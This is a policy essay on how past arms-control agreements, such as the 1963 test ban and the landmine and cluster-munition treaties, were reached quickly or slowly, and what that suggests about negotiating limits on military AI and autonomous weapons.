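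The notice period would be the hardest part to keep. In a crisis, A might send the vessels back without warning, fearing that B would use the seven days to prepare an attack.

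## Treaties that left out a dispute or a great power

A government can quickly drop a pledge, while a treaty is more binding but may take rivals years to negotiate. Some governments have reached agreement sooner by leaving out the question they could not settle, and others by going ahead without the countries that objected.

### The inspections that held up a test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout drifted far beyond the test sites. In 1954 it reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death. A 2001 study by two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

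Talks on ending all nuclear tests began in Geneva in October 1958, and the three governments stopped testing while they negotiated. The hard part was checking for underground tests. An explosion in the open air leaves radioactive particles that other countries can collect, but an underground one shakes the earth much like a small earthquake. That summer, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of about a thousand tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

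Washington wanted to send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. President Eisenhower also hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society, which was one of Moscow's reasons for refusing them. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American weapons scientists and military leaders opposed a test ban because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled one argument that the Soviets could test behind the moon.

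In the early 1960s American officials asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The administration later treated eight to ten as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev offered two or three at the end of 1962 and would not go higher.

Suppose inspectors chose among the 100 tremors at random and the Soviet Union held five secret tests a year. Twenty visits would have had about a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, five visits 23% and three visits 14%. Real inspectors would have raised all these chances by going to the most suspicious tremors first. But the final difference between the two sides' positions, three visits or five, had little effect on the chance of catching a cheat.

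By then the pause in testing had collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

### Ten days in Moscow

In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States proposed a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected the proposals until 2 July 1963, when Khrushchev said such a ban was feasible because it would avoid the argument over inspections. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June had also helped.

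American and British negotiators still hoped to ban all nuclear tests when talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. At the first meeting, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection and dismissed American assurances about spying. The Americans also tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew who were experts on underground tests, but nobody answered. So the negotiators left out underground tests and worked on a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and under water, which they finished on 25 July.

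The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, 77 days after the talks ended. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests, which would have required the on-site visits that worried the Kremlin. The ten days of talks in Moscow built on nearly five years of earlier ones, from which both sides had learned exactly which part they could not agree on.

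The treaty reduced fallout, which was its makers' main aim, but it did not stop the arms race. Kennedy had won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, and underground testing continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty made further agreements harder, because the public lost interest once the explosions were out of sight. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

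Kennedy had also hoped to keep China from getting the bomb, but China tested one in October 1964. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum cites, thinks the treaty still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because underground tests cost much more.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also left out a dispute. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a way of fighting. The United States and Britain wanted to ban only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the American version prevailed in a closed meeting, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020). Armies may therefore still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if the beam accidentally blinds someone, and they may also use lasers built to kill.

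Sweden and Switzerland took up the subject in 1986, and the Red Cross held four expert meetings on it between 1989 and 1991. Stop Killer Robots (2014) recounts that the committee in charge at the conference needed only four official meetings, and that states expected to object stayed silent. The United States had gone from opposing a ban to leading the support for it.

Campaigners like the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because governments adopted it before anyone had used the weapons widely. In its 2015 report *Precedent for Preemption*, Human Rights Watch argued that critics had raised the same concerns about these lasers as they now raise about autonomous weapons, including danger to civilians, the spread of the weapons, and the need to protect legitimate uses of the technology.

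Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little in common. Crootof combined two studies of past bans into a list of twelve conditions that favour success. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, if armies can get the same result another way, if no state has yet built the weapon into its forces, or if others can identify a violation. Only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons, whereas most of them favoured the laser ban. An army can stop an approaching driver by dazzling him temporarily, so it loses little by giving up lasers that blind permanently.

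Rosert and Sauer add that a blinding laser is a kind of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and switch on or off. Everyone can also imagine being blinded and fears it, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury that campaigners could show.

These objections apply most strongly to a general ban. Crootof thought that states might regulate weapons they would not prohibit, and Rosert and Sauer recommend a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. Such a duty would avoid having to sort weapons into good and bad ones, but it would not make compliance any easier to observe.

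### Going ahead without everyone

The same conference that banned blinding lasers could agree only on modest new limits on landmines, because it worked by consensus and several of its members used mines. Supporters of a complete ban then pursued one outside the conference. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

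The negotiators who accepted the invitation changed the rules so that only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, and those states could settle disputed points by a two-thirds vote. Other states could attend as observers. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part, tried to weaken the text and did not sign.

According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. It took effect about 29 months after Axworthy's invitation.

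Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. It gathered willing governments in February 2007, and they adopted a ban fifteen months later, in May 2008. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, says the landmine ban inspired this one. The cluster munitions ban entered into force in August 2010, again without the United States, Russia or China.

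| | Partial Test Ban | Landmine treaty | Cluster-munition treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the negotiators left out | Underground tests | States that opposed a ban | States that opposed a ban |
| Start of the successful talks | July 1963 | October 1996 | February 2007 |
| Agreed text or signature | 10 days later | 14 months later | 15 months later |
| Entry into force | October 1963 | March 1999 | August 2010 |
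| Main military powers outside | France, China | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

### What the non-members did

The United States is the best case for the claim that a treaty can influence a country that refuses to join. For most of the time since 1997, it has neither made nor exported anti-personnel mines, and it has used them only once since 1991, in Afghanistan, according to CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024). It stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty mainly because the Pentagon wanted mines for the defence of South Korea. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted fewer than a dozen non-members that still made the mines or insisted on the right to, and only three that were using them: Russia, Myanmar and, reportedly, North Korea.

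Some of this restraint began too early for the treaty to have caused it. The United States last used mines on a large scale six years before the signing, and it suspended exports before the Ottawa talks began. The campaign that produced the treaty probably also influenced American policy directly. The timing of the halt in production fits the treaty better.

Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* argues that treaties without the great powers can create expectations that even states outside them have to deal with. Birdsall's review of Bower's book of the same title reports that outside states engaged with the landmine rule instead of ignoring it, though some turned to alternative legal rules that would let them keep using mines in more situations. The book found weaker results for the International Criminal Court, which several great powers have also refused to join.

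The restraint has proved easy to reverse. The Trump administration loosened the American policy on mines in 2020, and the Biden administration tightened it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy without geographic limits on 2 December 2025. No legislative vote or notice to treaty partners was required. Restraint on cluster munitions has been similarly weak. Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined the treaty banning them, have both used them in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

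### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The landmine treaty has also lost members. Between 27 June and 20 August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the three Baltic states were out by the end of December, Finland followed early in 2026, and Poland left on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. Lithuania had already left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025.

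The remaining members expressed "regret" about the landmine withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought the wording too weak.

The five left partly because of a clause, meant to make the treaty last, that bars a member at war from withdrawing until the war is over. A government that expects an attack therefore has to leave beforehand. Ukraine did not leave in time. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, describes the resulting choice for Russia's neighbours, which have seen from the war that mines are still militarily useful and would face legal constraints if they were attacked while still bound by the treaty.

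The treaty has kept most of its members. It had 166 in 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), and still has 162, including the newcomer Lebanon, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But most of the 162 have no hostile neighbour outside the treaty, so their continued membership is weak evidence of how they would behave under threat.

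The five governments at least left openly, with six months' warning. If an AI treaty required the same notice, no member could lawfully leave during a week-long crisis, so it would have to keep the rule or visibly break it. The treaty would be in more danger during the tense years before a crisis, when governments can still leave and have reason to.

A rule that applied only in peacetime would weaken that reason to withdraw. A navy that needed an officer's approval for every shot in peacetime, but not after a rival attacked, would not need to withdraw to prepare for war. The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities applied only in peacetime. Such a rule would lapse once fighting began, but its aim is to prevent the first exchange of fire.

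### Narrow rules for AI

Governments that followed the approach of the 1963 test ban treaty would look for rules on military AI that rivals can verify from outside, or for which verification hardly matters. The table compares five possible rules.

| Rule | Can negotiators define it? | Can a rival check it? | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must order every nuclear launch | Yes | No | AI that gives warnings or recommends targets |
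| No interference with any nuclear command system | Poorly | Rarely | Little, on paper |
| No jamming, blinding or attacking of missile-warning satellites | Yes | Often | Intrusions into computer networks |
| No forged messages from the other government | Yes | It can detect many forgeries but seldom prove who made them | Other propaganda |
| Armed uncrewed surface vessels stay a kilometre from crewed warships | Yes | Yes, by radar | Aircraft, submarines and unarmed vessels |

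An agreement on nuclear launch would have to rule out standing orders. Otherwise a president could switch on an automatic system in January and claim in June, after it had fired, that a person had ordered the launch. The agreement could require a person with authority to order each launch after the event that prompts it. This would permit the Soviet Dead Hand as officers have described it, because someone in the bunker still decided whether to launch, but it would forbid a version that fired by itself.

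The rule would leave out the warning systems that inform a president's decision, much as the test ban left out underground tests. A president could therefore give an order based on a computer's false alarm without breaking the rule.

Outsiders could not check whether a country was obeying the rule against automated nuclear launch, but the largest nuclear powers would gain little by cheating, because they can already retaliate without handing the decision to a machine. A government that used an automatic system as a threat would have to prove that the system was on, which would also prove that it had broken the treaty.

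According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. The study concludes that similar conditions probably don't exist for AI as a whole. They do exist for the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions, at least among the largest powers, so this is the most promising subject for a binding agreement. Four nuclear-armed states have already said in political statements that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A treaty would also bind later governments and require states to give notice before withdrawing.

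A ban on interfering with a rival's nuclear command would be hard to write. Many satellites and cables carry both nuclear and ordinary military traffic, so a broad definition would protect much of a rival's forces in wartime. Listing the protected systems precisely would show the rival what to attack. Intelligence services would also object, because they want to read the other side's traffic, and software planted in a network to spy looks much like software planted to destroy it.

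Negotiators could leave the networks out, as their predecessors did with underground tests. The 1972 missile agreements offer a precedent, since they forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, without having to list them. A similar rule could cover satellites that detect missile launches. Their owner would notice at once if one's sensors stopped working, and could often trace a jamming signal or a laser to its source. A fault or a solar storm could still lead to a false accusation, so the rule would work better alongside a duty to report accidents.

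After the 1963 test ban, nuclear testing moved underground. The satellite rule would probably cause a similar shift, with rivals putting more effort into the networks, where an AI agent is also most likely to enter a warning system by mistake. The rule would be worth having, but it would leave most of the specifically AI-related danger in place.

The distance rule for uncrewed vessels is the easiest of the five to check, but A and B might do better to put it in an agreement between their navies than to wait for a treaty among many states.

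Public pressure would be weaker than in 1963. Parents then worried about radioactive strontium in food and told politicians so, but military AI has not produced a harm of that kind. A partial treaty could also have the test ban's side effects. Defence ministries might demand more money for whatever remained legal, and voters might conclude from a ban on automatic nuclear launches that governments had dealt with military AI.

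### A treaty without the United States, Russia and China

After the Geneva conference of November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. If they began in January 2027 and kept to the pace of the landmine talks, they could sign a treaty in March 2028 and it could enter into force in June 2029, more than two years before a CCW protocol is likely to. The 98 states on the campaigners' list would be the obvious participants.

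In a crisis among Washington, Moscow and Beijing, such a treaty could matter only indirectly.

Supporters of a treaty without the great powers can point out that it would supply an agreed definition, which those powers could later copy into their own agreement. It might also constrain them through their allies. An American commander in the South China Sea may need ports and airfields in the Philippines. If the Philippines had promised not to help anyone use a banned weapon, the United States might have to operate there without that weapon. But allies would probably ask for an exception like the one in the cluster-munition treaty, which lets members take part in operations with non-members that use the weapons.

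The 1963 test ban gives some support to the hope that states outside a treaty will eventually follow it. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, but France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. Both had learned to test underground by then, so they gave up less by stopping. A similar delay of eleven to seventeen years would be a long time in the development of AI.

There is more reason to doubt that shame will restrain governments with autonomous weapons than there was with mines. A mine leaves a crater, a casing and often a victim, so researchers can report who laid it and campaigners can shame the government responsible. Outsiders may be unable to tell when a government has broken a rule on autonomous weapons, and so be unable to shame it. Shame also works slowly, so it may influence what a defence ministry buys over ten years but will hardly stop a captain who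 believes that a missile is on its way.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would expose members whose rivals stayed out, as the landmine treaty exposed Russia's neighbours. Poland has just left the landmine treaty for that reason, and is unlikely to give up autonomous drones while Russia builds them. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, but India opposes one, and Pakistan would take a risk by binding itself alone. A treaty among willing states would therefore restrain both sides in a crisis only if both had joined, and the most dangerous pairs of rivals include at least one state that has so far refused.

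Negotiators could reduce this exposure by making the duties reciprocal. Many governments joined the 1925 ban on gas and germ warfare on the condition that they could still use such weapons against non-members or against anyone who used them first. The landmine treaty allows no such conditions. With such a condition, Poland could accept limits towards other members and keep its freedom towards Russia, so it would have less reason to leave. But its forces would still have the weapons ready near the Russian border, where an accident would be most dangerous.

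## What made some agreements quick

Washington and Moscow settled their agreement on launch notices in under a month in 1988, but Reagan had first proposed them six years earlier. How quick an agreement looks depends on the starting date, so the first table gives both the proposal and signature dates for twelve arrangements.

### Twelve arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Trigger | First proposed | Signed or announced | In effect | States needed | Binding | How others check |
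|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | December 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 2 | Yes | Hourly tests |
| Partial Test Ban | Fallout, Cuban missile crisis | 1959 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 3 | Yes | Own sensors |
| Incidents at Sea | Collisions in the 1960s | March 1968 | May 1972 | May 1972 | 2 | Yes | Own crews |
| Nuclear accident convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 1981 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 3 | Yes | Own sensors, in part |
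| Risk-reduction centres | No single event | November 1983 | September 1987 | Opened April 1988 | 2 | Yes | Routine use |
| Launch notices | No single event | 1982 | May 1988 | May 1988 | 2 | Yes | Own sensors |
| Nuclear initiatives | Soviet coup attempt, August 1991 | September 1991 | September and October 1991 | At once | 1, then 2 | No | No agreed means |
| Blinding-laser protocol | No single event | 1986 | October 1995 | July 1998 | 20 | Yes | No agreed means |
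| Landmine treaty | Civilian casualties | 1992, by campaigners | December 1997 | March 1999 | 40 | Yes | No inspectors |
| Cluster-munition treaty | Civilian casualties | Early 2000s | December 2008 | August 2010 | 30 | Yes | No inspectors |
| Anti-satellite pledge | Russian test, November 2021 | April 2022 | April 2022 | At once | 1 | No | Radar |
| Joint warning centre | Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | 1998 | June 2000 | Never opened | 2 | Yes | Shared staff |

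"States needed" means the number whose consent put the arrangement into effect. Many more joined some of them later.

The next table splits the time into stages. It omits the anti-satellite pledge, which the United States made without negotiating.

| Arrangement | Proposal to final talks | Final talks | Signature to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 4 months | 2 to 3 months | Same day; working link after 71 days |
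| Partial Test Ban | 4 years | 10 days | 2 months |
| Incidents at Sea | 43 months | 7 months | Same day |
| Nuclear accident convention | 5 years | 2 months | 1 month |
| Risk-reduction centres | 2 years | 22 months | 6 months |
| Launch notices | 6 years | Under a month | Same day |
| Nuclear initiatives | None | 1 month | At once |
| Blinding-laser protocol | 9 years | Four committee meetings | 33 months |
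| Landmine treaty | 4 years | 14 months | 15 months |
| Cluster-munition treaty | Several years | 15 months | 20 months |
| Joint warning centre | None | About 2 years | Never opened |

In at least six cases, more than three years passed between the first proposal and the talks that succeeded. The talks themselves were often short, as with the ten days in Moscow in 1963 and the two months after Chernobyl, but most of the work came earlier.

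### Five explanations

The most popular explanation for quick agreements is a recent scare. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), which is based partly on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, found that the great majority of successful arms treaties responded to a disaster or an imminent threat. The cases in the table are more mixed. Four scares (Cuba, Chernobyl, the Soviet coup attempt and the Russian anti-satellite test) led to a new arrangement within a year, but no disaster preceded the launch notices or the laser protocol. Scares mainly make talks start sooner, and negotiators still need a text to agree on.

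Most of the shortest talks started from a text or from years of earlier negotiation. The test-ban negotiators had nearly five years of talks behind them, the accident convention drew on guidelines published the year before, and the launch notices came from a half-finished treaty. New START included inspections but took only about a year to negotiate, because negotiators had already worked out many of the procedures for earlier treaties. But a draft can sit unused for years. Moscow repeatedly rejected the partial test ban before accepting it in 1963. Hatz describes a more ambitious proposal that failed, the American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan was detailed, and the atomic bomb had briefly made such ideas respectable, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

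The speed of an agreement depends less on how many parties negotiate it than on how many states must join before it takes effect. Two governments needed 50 months for the Incidents at Sea agreement and never opened their joint warning centre, while experts from 62 countries agreed on the accident convention in under four weeks. That convention needed three states to join and took effect in a month. The landmine treaty needed forty and took fifteen months.

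Most of the two-party agreements in the table put no limit on arsenals, which fits the fourth explanation. But Bush and Gorbachev gave up thousands of warheads in about a month, and the landmine treaty made its members destroy their stocks. In both cases, many of the governments had little use for the weapons, which explains the speed better than the absence of limits does. Bennett likewise found that successful treaties usually restrict weapons of limited military value. Bennett also found that governments agree more easily to limits on behaviour than to limits on numbers.

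The need for ratification slows only the last stage of an agreement, but it slows that stage a lot. Arrangements that took effect on signature or announcement had no delay, while the three that needed twenty or more ratifications took between 15 and 33 months. The US Senate can act quickly, as in 1963, when it approved the test ban 50 days after the signing. Winning its consent still takes concessions, and Kennedy promised more underground tests. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) argues that presidents with a dovish reputation lack credibility when they propose arms reductions, and can make up for it by winning endorsements from informed legislators.

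The lack of inspections might be a sixth explanation, since none of the twelve relied on them. The evidence from Bennett's ten treaties is mixed. The six without a dedicated verification system all took about three years or less to negotiate, but so did three of the four that had one. The fourth, the Chemical Weapons Convention, took about eight years to negotiate and then more than four years to enter into force. It is also one of the most effective of the ten, so a government that judged agreements by speed alone would have avoided it.

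### Why governments keep agreements informal

Governments can skip ratification by making an informal agreement. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons for doing so: to avoid a visible national pledge, to get around political obstacles to ratification, to reach agreement quickly and quietly, and to remain free to change or abandon the deal. Governments have used informal agreements for major matters too, including the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis.

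The same features that make informal agreements quick also make them less reliable. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. In 1981 the State Department said that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Reagan administration officials argued over that promise for another year before the president publicly endorsed it. The promise gave the unratified treaty some effect for about five years, but Reagan accused Moscow of violations, and the United States exceeded the treaty's limits in 1986.

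A promise can also be so vague that it misleads. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles for relations between the superpowers. Lipson cites the political scientist Alexander George, who called parts of it a "pseudoagreement" because they wrongly suggested that Washington had accepted the Soviet view of how the two should compete elsewhere in the world. The unpublished understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement could mislead in the same way.

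*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) treats an agreement's legal form, the depth of its obligations and its monitoring as separate choices. The launch-notice agreements are binding but require little, while the 1991 initiatives removed thousands of weapons from service without being binding. A government that wants a quick agreement can therefore promise less or make its promise less formal, and need not do both.

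The choice may also depend on whether domestic groups are involved. Opinio Juris' *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) suggests that these groups prefer treaties to softer substitutes, and that informal agreements are most common in technical fields where the groups have little presence. Naval signals and landmines fit this pattern, though the post expresses doubt that the groups are so naive about international law.

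Informal agreements have become more common. Kartchner and Pitman noted growing American interest in them after the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban and other treaties stalled. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that such agreements increasingly overshadow treaties in American practice. Their growing use doesn't prove that they work, however, and Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of the claim that some cooperation is best left informal.

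### Scares that produced little

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days after their emergency landing. The two countries already had a 1998 agreement to consult on maritime safety, but China did not accept a defence hotline until February 2008 or joint rules for encounters between aircraft until 2015. Washington wanted to make its surveillance flights safer, while Beijing wanted them to stop. In 1963, by contrast, Washington and Moscow both wanted a faster way to exchange messages in the next crisis.

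In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack. Washington and Moscow agreed the following July to add fax machines to the hotline, but Reagan had proposed that upgrade before the exercise. They did not agree to set up risk-reduction centres until 1987. Western leaders learned of the Soviet alarm only afterwards, and the public much later, so there was no popular pressure for a remedy as there was after Chernobyl.

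Three other scares had similarly weak results. The Norwegian rocket led to a centre that never opened. India's stray cruise missile has not led India and Pakistan to extend their launch notices to cruise missiles, and the Black Sea collision has not brought drones under the Incidents at Sea agreement.

Four of these nine scares led to a new arrangement within a year. Even if the nine were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 14% to 79%. They are not random, because people remember the crises that led to treaties and forget many of the others.

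### What a dozen cases can establish

A few cases can disprove a strict rule. The launch notices show that an agreement can be quick without a disaster, and the joint warning centre shows that having only two parties and no arms limits does not guarantee a quick one. But five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so twelve cases are too few to show how much each one contributes.

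The effect of relations between the rivals is hard to separate from that of the other factors. Bennett found that governments concluded most arms treaties in times of stability and relative peace, and relations were improving before both the 1972 and 1988 agreements. War on the Rocks disputes the claims that arms control requires good relations and that governments must deal with past cheating before they can cooperate again. The hotline supports the view that good relations aren't required, since the two governments agreed on it within eight months of nearly going to war.

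Larger datasets help, but none fully explains what made some agreements quick. Bennett identified 35 arms treaties and chose ten partly for their success. The interviewees agreed that many initiatives must have failed early, but could not describe them precisely enough for Bennett to identify. Bennett's best example of a failed initiative is a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, which India and Pakistan blocked because each thought it favoured the other. Kreps's dataset, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, is a better starting point because it covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect. But its dates of signature and entry into force measure the wait for ratification, not the length of the talks.

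In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used a database of 128 agreements to study why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. Neither the number of verification mechanisms nor whether an agreement had two parties or many had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between signing and ratification. The researchers suspect domestic politics, but they could not test this with their data. Their result is also of little use for explaining talks that collapsed over inspections, because those never produced a treaty to sign.

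Statistical evidence links end dates to faster negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements on many subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Negotiators may bargain harder over terms that will last. But agreements on easy subjects may also be more likely to have end dates, so adding one would not necessarily halve the negotiating time. The Incidents at Sea agreement ran for three years at a time and renewed automatically unless a party gave notice, so both navies could try the rules without committing to them permanently.

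### A possible schedule for AI

The schedule below is inferred from these precedents, with times counted from December 2026. It shows what could happen if each condition were met, not what is likely.

| When | Step | Condition | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within months | Washington and Beijing run daily tests of their AI incident channel | Each assigns an office with staff on duty | Hotline |
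| Within months | The United States declares that its uncrewed craft will follow existing encounter rules | An order from the president or the Pentagon | Anti-satellite pledge |
| Within months | Both governments publish the same sentence on human involvement | Agreed wording in English and Chinese | 2024 Lima statement |
| One to three years | US-China encounter rules cover uncrewed craft | Both navies receive instructions to negotiate | Incidents at Sea |
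| One to three years | The two governments report stray AI systems within 24 hours | Companies must first report to their own governments | Nuclear accident convention |
| One to three years | A treaty among willing states enters into force, about mid-2029 | A host invites them in early 2027 and drops the consensus rule | Landmine treaty |
| Later | A CCW protocol enters into force, in late 2031 at the earliest | Every party accepts a binding text in 2028 | Blinding-laser protocol |
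| Later | A treaty requires a person to order every nuclear launch | The United States, Russia and China all ratify it | Partial Test Ban |
| No date | Inspectors check limits on autonomy in weapons | They can examine software without learning military secrets | Chemical Weapons Convention |

The steps for the first months require few resources and no legislative approval. The encounter rules are the least certain of the middle group. Talks on them might take only seven months, as in 1971 and 1972, but the Soviet Union first took 32 months to agree to talk.

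Governments can draft an agreement in advance so that it is ready when a scare occurs. For autonomous systems, that work is at an early stage. According to Founders Pledge, a participant at the 2023 CNAS workshop believed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than everyone had previously spent on them combined. A few naval officers and lawyers from each side could advance the work in a year, even while their governments refused to negotiate. Their leaders would then have a specific text to sign after a collision.

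### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts of a treaty are few and mostly pessimistic. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, the user crule posted a question about whether the United States will sign a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. The forecasters' combined estimate fell from 11% in December 2024 to 5% by October 2025, with 48 people taking part.

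Both estimates predate the Geneva decision of November 2026, which gives little reason to raise them. The parties will not settle the instrument's legal form until 2028, and the United States opposed binding rules. The question concerns only a prohibition, so a treaty that regulated the weapons might not count, and a two-page naval agreement with China certainly would not.

Specialists have predicted the direction of the talks reasonably well, but the outcomes of individual meetings less well. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026, and they have not begun. In August 2026, Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* reported that observers doubted whether the expert group could agree on its text, but also that its members might share an interest in preventing a collapse. The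 group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

Official targets can be a poor guide to when states will reach an agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 (Creutz 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). With less than a month of 2026 left, they have not started to negotiate one.

### Whether partial measures delay a treaty

Supporters of a treaty worry that smaller steps will take its place, because a government under pressure at home could point to a hotline or a voluntary code as proof that it had acted. Puscas found that several groups of states at the UN talks, including the Non-Aligned Movement, warned against using confidence-building measures as a substitute for binding rules. Pakistan argued that such measures make sense only alongside binding rules.

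Campaigners also think the time for preliminary steps has passed, and their level of support gives them reason to fear another round of voluntary measures. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries that favour a binding instrument, compared with 98 in another campaign count, and said that states already had a text to negotiate from. Article 36's *New analysis* argues that rising international tension makes new rules more urgent. After the September session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported record support for negotiations, even though the UN group had watered down its final report.

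The Partial Test Ban is the best historical evidence for the objection. Public interest faded once the explosions moved underground, and governments took another 33 years to complete a comprehensive ban. The positions of individual governments also support it. Russia and Türkiye have both supported confidence-building measures at the talks without treating them as a step towards a treaty, and in Geneva the United States proposed five more years of work on optional guidelines.

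Britain replied in 2023 that confidence-building measures do not rule out a later treaty and that states would need them to carry it out. Some binding agreements have followed informal steps. Bush and Putin announced cuts in long-range weapons in November 2001 and put them into a treaty six months later. States later based binding conventions on the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The nuclear accident guidelines of 1985 became a convention the next year.

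The order of events does not prove that the informal step caused the treaty. Without Chernobyl, the guidelines might have stayed voluntary for decades. States did not adopt the main human rights covenants until 1966, and the covenants did not enter into force until 1976. The European security process that began at Helsinki in 1975 still relies largely on political commitments, and the anti-satellite pledge has not produced a treaty.

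A weak measure can speed up a stronger one. Campaigners were so dissatisfied with the CCW's modest landmine limits of May 1996 that they backed a separate process, which produced a complete ban 19 months later.

A hypothetical example shows how much delay a partial measure could cause and still be worthwhile. Suppose a protocol is five years away and would prevent four dangerous incidents a year, while an incident channel could start now and prevent one other incident a year. The channel would prevent five incidents during the wait, so it would be worthwhile unless it delayed the protocol by more than fifteen months. If the rivals had only a one-in-ten chance of ever joining the protocol, each year of delay would allow 0.4 more incidents on average, and the break-even delay would be twelve and a half years.

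The risk of delay also depends on whether the two efforts compete for the same people and cover the same subject. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not take up the time of the Geneva experts, who met for only ten days in 2026, and it covers accidents that a weapons protocol would leave out. But the optional guidelines that the United States proposed would have kept those experts working until late 2031 on the same weapons as the protocol.
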